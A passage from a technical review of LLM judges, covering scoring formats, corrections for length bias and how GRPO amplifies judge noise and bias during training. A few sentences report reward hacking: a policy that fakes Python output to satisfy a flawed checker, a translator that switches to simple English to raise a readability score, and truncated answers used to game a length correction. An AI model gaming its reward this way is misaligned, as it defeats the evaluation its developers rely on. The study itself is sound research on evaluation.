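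The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Reversing the order raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores from 0.57 to 0.58 on one benchmark and from 0.55 to 0.58 on another. For Qwen3 8B, it raised the correlation on one benchmark and lowered it on the other. Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats such as a descending order, but these differences are too small and mixed to support a general rule. Keeping the format fixed still matters, because scores collected before and after such a change aren't comparable.

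Adding an example answer worth full marks had a clearer benefit. It changed 35% to 49% of the scores and generally brought them closer to human ratings. When the example answer was labelled with a lower score, several judges' scores moved towards that score.

### Correcting for favourite numbers

Two methods try to remove a judge's preference for certain numbers from its token probabilities. Fujinuma uses contrastive decoding, which subtracts the preferences of a smaller model from the same family:

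adjusted score for a token = log p(main model) − λ log p(smaller model)

Here λ controls the strength of the correction. If both models favour 4 for no good reason, the subtraction partly cancels that preference. Averaged over the four ranges, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.39 to 0.44 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 0.34 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B. But without correction, Qwen reached 0.47 on the 1–5 range and Llama reached 0.43 on the 3–7 range. Tuning λ and choosing the range both require human ratings, but only the correction requires a second model.

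Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure the preference directly by asking the judge for random numbers. A judge without favourites would pick each of n scores with probability 1/n. If it actually picks score s with probability r(s), the correction is

corrected weight of s = p(s) × [1 / (n × r(s))]^λ

Suppose a judge picks 7 in 30% of its random draws from 1 to 10. At λ = 1, the correction divides the weight of 7 by three. The best version of the method puts the grading instructions before the request for a random number, because those instructions change which numbers the judge tends to pick.

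Across five judges, this version raised the average rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.38 for summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of the second gain came from one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For rating the helpfulness of chat answers, the task closest to the ice example, the average rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. The number a judge picks most often at random isn't always the one it overuses when grading. On the helpfulness task, most of the judges gave too many 3s but seldom chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

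### True/false verdicts, ratings and critiques

Rubric judges usually return true or false for each criterion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared this with a rating from 0 to 10 per criterion, and measured what happened when each format supplied the reward. They trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, sampling groups of eight answers. The tie rate of a group is

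tie rate = number of answer pairs with equal rewards / number of answer pairs

Suppose six of the eight rewards are 0.8, one is 0.6 and one is 0. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and the six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs, so the tie rate is 15/28, or 54%. Tied answers receive the same advantage, so training can't favour one over the other. If all eight rewards are equal, the group provides no signal.

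Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings. A reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies on four test sets, and the policies trained on ratings did better in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, they did better in seven of eight. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings matched the reference verdicts less often than its true/false verdicts did. Zhang, Li and colleagues conclude that finer rewards can help training without being more accurate.

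The evidence that training with ratings produces better models than training with true/false verdicts is thin. If the formats were equally good, ratings would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On HealthBench, for example, one policy scored 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 with true/false verdicts, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.014. Only five of the 16 gaps exceed the sum of the two standard deviations, and four of those five favour ratings. The reduction in ties is well supported, but its benefit for the trained model is uncertain.

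The same study varied where the judge writes its critique. Putting the verdict before the critique produced the best policy, or tied for it, in 12 of 16 cases. By the same standard, verdict-first clearly beat critique-first in five cases, all with the small training judge, Qwen2.5 3B, and clearly lost in one, with the larger judge. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a poor critique may distort a weak judge's verdict.

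A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, though the prompt's instruction to write one can. Adding the critique made a clear difference in only two of the 16 cases, compared with giving a verdict alone. A developer who doesn't plan to read the critiques can probably leave them out to save tokens.

Grading all the criteria in one call is cheaper than grading each in a separate call. But it increased the tie rate in seven of eight settings and made the small judge more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. The larger judge was much less affected.

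### Which format to use

When token probabilities are available and the judge doesn't need to reason before scoring, the best-supported choice is a short scale with the mean score weighted by those probabilities. For a hosted reasoning judge, the practical alternative is to grade each answer several times and average the scores. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so a developer should test both methods on some answers that people have rated.

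None of these formats removes a judge's preference for length. Suppose padding the short ice answer moves ten percentage points of probability from 7 to 8. The most likely integer is still 7, but the weighted mean rises from 7.05 to 7.15. The weighted mean turns a tie into a small advantage for the padded answer, which makes the bias easier to measure but also lets it affect the ranking.

| Format | Cost per answer | What it removes | What remains besides length bias |
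| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sampled integer | One grading | Nothing | All the noise, many ties |
| Likeliest integer | One grading | Most sampling noise | Many ties, flips on close calls |
| Average of k samples | k gradings | All but 1/k of the noise variance, many ties | Preferences for certain numbers |
| Weighted mean, score only | One short grading, with token probabilities | Sampling noise in the score, nearly all ties | Preferences for certain numbers, effects of the prompt |
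| Weighted mean after reasoning | One long grading, with token probabilities | Sampling noise in the final token only | Noise from the reasoning |
| Average of k gradings with reasoning | k long gradings | All but 1/k of the noise variance, including noise from the reasoning | Errors that recur in every run |
| Correction for favourite numbers | Token probabilities, human ratings for tuning, and a second model or random-number prompts | Part of the preference for certain numbers | Preferences that the correction misses |
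| Rating instead of true/false for each criterion | The same number of gradings | Some ties | Noise in each rating |

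## Correcting scores for length

Repeating the gradings or taking a weighted mean does not remove a judge's preference for length from the scores. A developer can try to remove it by changing the prompt, adjusting the scores afterwards, or retraining the judge. Adjusting the scores requires an estimate of how many points length adds, and if that estimate is poor, the adjusted scores can rank answers less accurately than the original ones.

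### Telling the judge to ignore length

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the judge's prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the usual options, either telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length or cutting all answers to a fixed length before judging. Judges don't always follow such instructions, as the test by Lukassen and colleagues showed. Cutting can remove the conclusion of a good answer while keeping any padding at the start.

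A new prompt can also raise a judge's agreement with people without reducing its length bias. In *Judging the Judges*, a prompt with step-by-step analysis and a rubric, run with the answers in both orders, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 7.5 percentage points but also raised its length bias from +0.24 to +0.36. After changing the prompt, a developer therefore needs to repeat the padding test as well as the comparison with human ratings.

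### The length-controlled AlpacaEval regression

The best-known statistical correction was designed for pairwise comparisons. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 Turbo compares each of a model's answers with one from a fixed baseline model and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The baseline's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, but it rose to 64.3% when the baseline was prompted to give as much detail as possible and fell to 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise.

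Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the judge's preference as

P(model preferred) = logistic[ M + φ × tanh(d/s) + I ]

M is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The length difference on one instruction is d, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and tanh levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The correction has four steps:

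1. Fit the regression to all the models together to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a model doesn't change earlier results.
3. Set the length term to zero, which predicts the preference if both answers had the same length.
4. Average the predictions over all the instructions.

Suppose M and I are 0, φ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The regression predicts a 65% preference for the longer answer, and removing the length term lowers this to 50%.

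With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. The correction had less effect on some other models. Claude 2.1's win rate still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%, a difference of 12 points compared with 15 before, though its concise answers may really have been worse. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it. The method remained in use the following year, for example in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

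A model's developer can exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression then attributed the shortened answers' losses to their length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%.

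### Adapting the regression to pointwise scores

A pointwise score involves no baseline answer, so the regression uses each answer's own length, and a separate constant for each prompt replaces the instruction term:

score = constant for the prompt + b × log₂(length) + remainder

With this logarithm, b is the number of points per doubling of length. The constant accounts for what the answers to one prompt share, such as the prompt's difficulty. Suppose two answers to the ice question have 100 and 200 words and score 7.8 and 8.2, while two travel plans have 400 and 800 words and score 6.8 and 7.2. Within each prompt, the score rises by 0.4 points per doubling, but a single line fitted to all four answers falls by 0.32 because the travel plans are longer and score lower.

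The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect several answers of different lengths to each prompt and score them in a format that produces few ties.
2. Subtract the prompt's average score from each score, and the prompt's average log₂(length) from each log₂(length).
3. Multiply the two deviations for each answer, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared length deviations. The result is b.
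4. Calculate corrected score = score − b × log₂(length / reference length).

The correction breaks every tie by length. If two answers both score 8 and b is positive, the shorter one always wins. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, Llama 3 70B gave both answers the same score in 27% of pairs on a 10-point scale, so length alone would have decided those comparisons.

The choice of reference length doesn't affect the ranking of answers to the same prompt. Using the prompt's median length avoids penalizing every answer to a question that requires a long answer. When the answers come from several models, the regression also needs a constant for each model, like M in the AlpacaEval regression. Otherwise a strong model that happens to write long answers will raise b, and its quality will look like length bias.

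With b at 0.4 and a reference length of 400 words, an 800-word answer's score drops from 8.2 to 7.8. A 400-word answer that scored 8.0 keeps its score and now ranks first. The formula should be applied only within the range of lengths used to fit it, since it would add almost 3.5 points to a one-word answer.

### When the slope includes useful content

The longer answer led by 0.2 points, so the reversal is right only if length itself adds more than 0.2 of the 0.4 points per doubling. Longer answers often contain more information, as Hu and colleagues argued, and the regression can't separate that from padding. Suppose padding accounts for 0.1 points per doubling and useful content for the other 0.3:

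| | 400-word answer | 800-word answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's score | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Corrected with the regression slope (0.4) | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Corrected with the padding slope (0.1) | 8.0 | 8.1 |

The longer answer's content is worth 0.1 points more, but the regression correction puts it 0.2 points behind the shorter one. The correction in effect ranks answers by how far they exceed the typical score for their length, so an 800-word answer can be better than a 400-word one and still rank below it if it is only average for its length.

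A slope from padding experiments avoids this problem. The developer divides the average change in score from such an experiment by the number of doublings:

padding slope = average change in score / log₂(padded length / original length)

If padding answers to four times their length raises scores by 0.2 points on average, the slope is 0.1 points per doubling of length. With the ice judge's typical noise of 0.62 points, a gain of 0.2 equals two standard errors when about 77 pairs of original and padded answers are used, grading each version once. Padding answers to only twice their length would halve the expected gain and require about four times as many pairs to reach two standard errors.

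The slope also depends on the kind of padding, so the test should use the kind that appears in real answers. It needs repeating for each judge, because some judges penalise length. For those judges the slope is negative, so the correction adds points to long answers.

Health benchmarks use a method somewhere between regression and padding. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of requests from clinicians, adjusts each score by

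adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000 characters)

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) similarly fits a line to each model's average score and answer length under three prompts that ask for different levels of detail. Comparing each model with itself keeps differences between models out of the slope. But a model that tries to be brief may leave out facts as well as filler, so the slope can still reflect differences in useful content.

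The size of such an adjustment can determine which system scores higher. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares two training rewards for a medical model, one that adds up separate verdicts on each rubric criterion and one that uses a single overall score from the judge. On HealthBench Professional, the model trained on separate verdicts scored 68.3 against the other's 64.1 before the adjustment, and 44.6 against 53.5 after it. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, the adjustment lowered its score from 56.2 to 3.8. Its answers were about twice as long as the other model's, and they also met more of the rubric's positive criteria (89.6% against 72.9% during training). Neither the raw nor the adjusted scores measure how much of that extra coverage a clinician would want.

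A straight line can also fit the relationship between length and score poorly. In *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on 525 HealthBench Professional cases, answers shorter than 2,000 characters averaged a rubric score of 0.47. The average was 0.68 for answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. The adjustment would give the shortest answers extra points, although they met the fewest criteria. These averages mix different questions, so they don't show that lengthening a particular answer would help. Plotting scores against length before fitting a line would show where they level off, or whether they rise and then fall, as Mohanty and colleagues found.

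### Comparing answers of similar length

Comparing only answers of similar length avoids the need to estimate a slope. With pointwise scores, the developer pairs two models' answers to the same prompt, discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than, say, 20%, and counts how often each model's answer scores higher. This fails when one model always writes 200 words and another always writes 600, because no pairs remain.

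Hu and colleagues corrected for length in AlpacaEval by creating new reference answers. GPT-4 answered every instruction five times, in ranges of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words, and the judge compared each test answer with the reference in the same range. They then compared this method, AdapAlpaca, with the judgements of 25 human participants. The table shows win rates in percent. "Original" means the usual AlpacaEval reference, which averages 364 words.

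| Test answers | People, original | Judge, original | Length-controlled | People, matched | Judge, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, concise | 10.81 | 15.96 | 35.16 | 29.56 | 28.44 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.61 | 65.83 | 54.13 | 56.02 | 55.36 |
| GPT-4, detailed and logical | 66.70 | 70.16 | 49.37 | 58.88 | 57.81 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.67 | 11.10 | 25.73 | 7.24 | 6.10 |
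| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.24 | 13.20 | 31.03 | 8.56 | 7.40 |

People gave GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 10.81%, while the length-controlled win rate was 35.16%. The participants chose between a concise answer and a fuller one, and mostly preferred the fuller one. The regression estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers had the same length. Hu and colleagues see the 24-point gap as evidence against the regression, but because of this difference, the gap doesn't by itself show overcorrection. The uncorrected win rate of 15.96% is clearly better for predicting which of two existing answers people will choose.

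The human win rate against length-matched references is a fairer test of the regression. For GPT-4's concise answers, that win rate was 29.56%, so the regression's estimate was about 6 points too high rather than 24. The estimate was 2 points too low for the detailed answers and almost 10 points too low for the answers meant to be both detailed and logical. For the concise answers from Llama and Qwen, matching the lengths hardly changed the human win rates, and the regression's estimates were 18 points too high for Llama and 22 for Qwen.

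These results suggest that the regression overcorrects, especially for concise answers, but the matching is too coarse to show exactly how much. The shortest references averaged 146 words, so a 40-word answer could still be compared with one more than three times as long. Writing to a word limit may also have changed the quality of the references. The judge came within about 1.2 points of the human win rate in every matched comparison, which is good evidence that GPT-4 and people agree when length differs less.

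### Calibrating a reward after the fact

A correction can also follow a curve instead of a straight line. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, developed one for trained reward models that needs only a set of answers, their lengths and their rewards:

1. For each answer, select the answers closest to it in length, typically a third of the data.
2. Fit a line to their rewards, giving more weight to answers that are closer in length.
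3. Refit the line several times with less weight on outliers.
4. Subtract the line's value at the answer's length from the answer's reward.

Subtracting the whole curve assumes that better answers are on average no longer than worse ones. When this is false, the developer can multiply the curve by a constant γ before subtracting it. In the example with a regression slope of 0.4 and a padding slope of 0.1, γ would be 0.25.

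Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models on the answer pairs in RewardBench. Calibration raised the average benchmark score by 2.93 points, or 3.11 when combined with a fixed penalty per character. The worst result was a loss of about one point. The correlation between reward and length weakened from an average of 0.29 to 0.02. In a separate test with smaller samples, about 300 scored answers were enough for most of the gain in accuracy.

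On RewardBench, however, always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time, so weakening a preference for length tends to raise accuracy. Subtracting 1.4 times the curve did slightly better than subtracting it once, as one would expect. Where the better answers are usually longer, the same correction could lower accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also used the calibrated rewards to choose training examples for Llama 3 8B. With one of the reward models, the trained model's length-controlled win rate was 51.4%, compared with 41.8% when the original rewards were used, and its answers were 22% shorter. It also averaged 61.9 on eight other benchmarks, against 60.5 with the original rewards, though both averages were below the 62.7 that Llama 3 8B had before this training.

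One of Huang and colleagues' results applies directly to prompted judges. Calibrating GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on AlpacaEval raised their rank correlation with an early 2024 version of Chatbot Arena from 0.927 to 0.974, almost the same as with the length-controlled regression (0.975). On a later version of Chatbot Arena with more models, the correlation rose only from 0.944 to 0.947. They didn't test a prompted judge that scores single answers. The procedure would work on such scores, but the developer should first subtract each prompt's average score, as in the regression.

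A correction fitted to one set of answers can fail on another. Fein and colleagues tried to correct reward models with a probe, a small model that detects length-related information in the reward model's internal activations. Training had already overcorrected some of these reward models for length. On a newer version of RewardBench, the correction raised one model's correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44. This increase is a good reason to repeat the padding test on the answers the scorer will grade, though it doesn't prove that the bias grew, because longer answers can also be better.

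### Training the scorer to separate length from content

A developer who can train the scorer can use edited answers to teach it to distinguish length from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. They used GPT-4o-mini to write versions with the same content but a different length, and versions with the same length but different content.

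Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Kim and colleagues treat the pair as biased if most changes to length alone reverse that preference. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. They shorten A to B's length without changing its meaning and train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also train it to prefer A to a version of A that is equally long but has worse content.

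They tested the result on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with those votes only 24.9% of the time, and full retraining raised this to 49.3%. That removes most of a strong preference for length, but random guessing would get 50%. The retrained model's average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 50.6%, so there is only weak evidence that it recognises good content. The training labels are also questionable, because the model's own reversals determined which answer counted as better and no person checked them.

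The policies trained with these reward models give somewhat better evidence. Training a policy with the retrained reward model instead of the original made its answers about 45% shorter and raised their uncorrected win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%, although such win rates usually favour longer answers.

Removing the influence of length everywhere can also hurt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained a reward model with separate outputs for quality and length, and a third output that decides from the prompt how much length should count:

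reward = quality + weight for the prompt × length reward

Bu and colleagues compared their reward model with a standard one and with two that reduce the influence of length for all prompts. One of those two was trained on balanced data, and the other, ODIN, separates length from quality. The test pairs came from WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between answers to questions. The researchers split the pairs into "length-neutral" and "length-sensitive" groups according to the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers.

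| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors, length-neutral | Errors, length-sensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The two uniform corrections reduced errors in one group but added so many in the other that overall accuracy fell. The adaptive model was only one percentage point more accurate than the standard one, but its rewards had almost no correlation with length (−0.02, compared with 0.51). The groups were split by which answer people preferred, not by an independent judgement of how much detail each question needed, so some "length-sensitive" preferences may reflect a human bias towards length.

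A developer can't do any of this training on a hosted judge whose weights are unavailable, but can still use the edited pairs to test it. The developer can also imitate the adaptive model by measuring a padding slope for each type of task. If padding raises the scores of factual answers by 0.3 points per doubling of length and doesn't change the scores of essays, only the factual answers need a correction.

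## How group-based reinforcement learning amplifies scoring errors

A length correction rarely removes the whole bias. The remaining bias may be too small to matter on a leaderboard, but it can matter much more in GRPO, which compares a policy's answers to the same prompt with each other. These answers are often similar in quality, so the judge's errors can account for most of the differences between their scores.

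### How much of the advantage reflects quality

Suppose a score is the sum of quality, a length bias and noise, and the three parts vary independently within a group. Let q, l and n be their standard deviations, and s the standard deviation of the whole score. Independent variances add up:

s² = q² + l² + n²

GRPO subtracts the group mean from each score and divides by s. Neither step changes a correlation, so the advantage correlates with quality exactly as strongly as the score does. The covariance between score and quality is q², because the other two parts are independent of quality. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

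correlation of advantage with quality = q² / (q × s) = q / s

By the same argument, the correlation with length is l/s. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for any reward that is the sum of several parts. The result holds for large groups. In small groups, the correlation varies from group to group.

The table applies the formula to scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

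| Group | Quality (q) | Length (l) | Noise (n) | Whole score (s) | Correlation with quality | Correlation with length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Varied answers | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.047 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Similar answers | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.037 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Similar answers, average of nine grades | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Similar answers, no noise at all | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

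When the spread in quality falls from 0.03 to 0.01, the correlation with quality drops from 0.64 to 0.27, and length becomes the better predictor of the advantage. Averaging nine grades divides the noise by three and raises the correlation with quality to 0.41. But it raises the correlation with length by the same factor, to 0.82, so length still has twice the influence of quality.

The parts may not be independent, in which case the general formula adds covariances:

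correlation with quality = (q² + covariance of quality with the other parts) / (q × s)

If the longer answers in the second row also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two parts, the advantage's correlation with quality rises to 0.50. If they tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to exactly zero, and training on that group would have no effect on quality.

### What dividing by the spread does

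Dividing by s doesn't affect these correlations, but it affects how strongly each group influences the policy. Rewards of 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Rewards of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 give the same advantages, although the differences are ten times smaller. The advantages are all zero only when all the rewards are equal. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard implementations set them to zero in that case. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

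Dividing by the standard deviation does less harm with yes-or-no rewards. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51, according to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026). The standard deviation of judge scores has no such lower limit. If seven answers get 0.80 and one gets 0.81, the higher-scoring answer has an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight with yes-or-no rewards.

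*Many Right Answers* studies this problem in a recommender system whose reward is the share of human responders who named an item. An item named by one of 40 responders can earn the same advantage as one named by all 40. One training run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but a run with a different model and a length control trained normally, so the paper treats the extreme amplification as a worst case.

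The danger is greatest with scoring formats that have little noise and few ties, such as the probability-weighted mean, because a gap of 0.01 can then determine which answers in the group are reinforced. Noise in a judge's scores keeps the spread, s, from shrinking that far, but most of the score differences enlarged by dividing by s are then noise. Between the first two rows of the table, s falls from 0.047 to 0.037, so the division enlarges differences in the second group by only a quarter more than those in the first.

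### Why noise slows learning and length bias redirects it

Zheng, Yang and colleagues calculated how often noise gives an answer an advantage with the wrong sign. For an answer whose quality is one standard deviation from the mean of a group of G answers,

probability of the correct sign = Φ[ (q/n) / √(1 − 1/G) ]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With groups of eight, the probability is 86% for the varied answers in the table and 64% for the similar ones, and averaging nine grades brings it back to 86%. The formula leaves out length. If length adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the three probabilities become 81%, 62% and 68%, so most of the benefit of regrading disappears.

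A wrong sign caused by noise does limited damage, because noise averages out over many prompts. In the second row of the table, length bias raises the advantage of an answer one standard deviation longer than average by 0.53. Noise contributes 0.80 to the standard deviation of a single advantage, but over 1,000 answers its chance association with length shrinks to about 0.80/√1,000, or 0.025. The 0.53 from length bias doesn't shrink with more answers, as long as the judge favours length on most prompts. Length is also rewarded more consistently than quality, because extra words can raise the score on almost any prompt, while a fact about the lattice structure of ice improves one answer.

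In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with a perfect answer checker, then built errors into the checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final performance. When the checker accepted every answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled below the normal level. When it instead accepted every answer containing "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, because the policy learned to write Python-like code and invent its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training didn't predict which outcome would occur.

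These rewards were yes-or-no and used artificial triggers, so the severity may not carry over to a judge with a mild length bias, but the mechanism should carry over because any policy can produce longer answers. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) found the same difference in models that grade themselves. When the total amount of error was the same, errors that depended on the policy did more harm than independent ones.

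Random errors aren't always harmless. For yes-or-no verdicts, the strength of the signal depends on

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

A judge's J is the share of good answers it passes minus the share of bad answers it passes, so a judge that passes 70% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has a J of 0.5. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning slows as J falls, stops at zero and reverses below zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and found that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The effect also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed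 when they were flipped for 30%.

### Discriminative collapse

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) calls the problem with similar answers discriminative collapse. As a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike, and a pointwise judge scores them all in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The judge's noise doesn't shrink with the range, so GRPO turns that noise into full-sized advantages, and training stalls or makes the policy worse.

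This agrees with the derivation above, but the direct evidence is a figure for one example query. Zhang, Chen and colleagues scored a group of answers once to measure the spread within the group, then scored each answer repeatedly to measure the noise. The two were similar in size. The spread of single scores already includes the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation 90% as large as that of the observed scores, everything else that separates the answers has one only 44% as large, and some of that may be length bias.

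One query can't show how common this is or whether it gets worse during training. A developer could find out by saving groups of answers from several stages of training, regrading them, and separating the noise variance from the variance between answers, as in a repeat-grading test. The paper's training results fit the diagnosis, since GRPO with pointwise scores left the average win rate on travel planning unchanged at 16.4%. But a judge that ignored the important differences between answers could produce the same result without any noise.

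Zhang, Chen and colleagues also suggest that the judge's scores become noisier when it can't distinguish between good answers. This is hard to reconcile with pointwise scoring, in which the judge scores each answer separately. Scores might be noisier for good answers than for bad ones, but the similarity between answers in a group can't be the cause.

The more important weakness is that *ArenaRL* counts the preference for length as noise, although regrading doesn't reduce it. In the second row of the table, the two errors together have a standard deviation of 0.036. If both were random, averaging nine grades would reduce this to 0.012, but with the length bias it falls only to 0.022. Zhang, Chen and colleagues replace the scores with tournament rankings, discussed in a later section on comparing answers.

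### Correcting rewards for random errors

If a developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a simple formula gives yes-or-no rewards that are right on average:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / J

In GRPO this correction has no effect. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and standardizing within the group cancels both steps. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, therefore also replace the group's standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. Their analysis shows that noise multiplies the update by

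J × (standard deviation without errors / standard deviation with errors)

The rates above give a J of 0.5, which shrinks the update to 50% of its proper size when half the answers to a prompt are correct, and to 31% when 90% are correct. Errors inflate the spread of scores more when the true spread is small, so prompts whose answers vary least in quality lose the most signal.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, with trained reward models as the graders. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one grader and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. But a run with the first grader that corrected only the rewards reached 72.8%. They argue that this correction leaves the advantages unchanged, so the 3.7-point drop from 76.5% is probably ordinary variation between runs. That drop is larger than the full method's gain with either grader.

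The results were more consistent for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With artificial errors, the correction improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and error rates. But when all prompts share the same error rates, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, but it doesn't identify any mistaken verdicts. Egashira and colleagues similarly describe an earlier correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

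The method also assumes that every bad answer is equally likely to pass. A judge that passes long bad answers more often than short ones breaks this assumption, and multiplying the advantages by 1/J would also strengthen the push towards longer answers.

### When one part of the reward dominates

Developers often add a judge's score to other rewards, such as a format check. Under the same formula, the reward that varies most within a group has the most influence on training. Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and half the answers pass a format check worth one point, so the format reward has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two rewards are independent, the correlation between the advantage and the judge's score is only 0.06. The policy will learn little besides format until nearly all the answers pass the check. In the extreme case, where the judge gives every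 answer in a group the same score, *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that the score adds nothing to the ranking of those answers.

Ichihara and colleagues observed this in translation. They rewarded small models for accuracy and readability, and the readability score varied more. When GRPO trained Llama 3.2 3B to translate English into Japanese, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese, which the readability formula rated highly. With Chinese as the target language, the share of outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%.

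Dropping the division by the standard deviation didn't help, and 70.7% of the outputs were then not in Chinese. This follows from the formula, because the division doesn't affect which part dominates. Standardizing each part separately within the group before adding them reduced the share to 5.6%. *GDPO* (2026) does the same and then rescales the sum over the whole batch, the set of answers used for one update.

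Standardizing the parts requires a separate score for each, but a judge's score isn't divided into quality and length. Standardizing also gives every part equal weight, even one that varies mostly because of noise. Two conflicting parts can also cancel out. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to prefer long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. With separate standardization, Llama's reward-model score moved only from 5.26 to 5.28, and its length reward stayed at 0.42. The policy therefore learned almost nothing, though they consider this the right outcome for two opposing goals.

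### Training without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO for a different reason. When rewards are simply right or wrong, this division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A question with a 95% success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate. They called their version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right".

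With judge scores, removing the division gives groups with a small spread less influence on the policy. In the table, quality's contribution falls from 0.03 to 0.01 as the answers become similar, while length's contribution stays at 0.02 instead of growing. But length still contributes twice as much as quality in the similar group, so this change limits the amplification without removing the bias.

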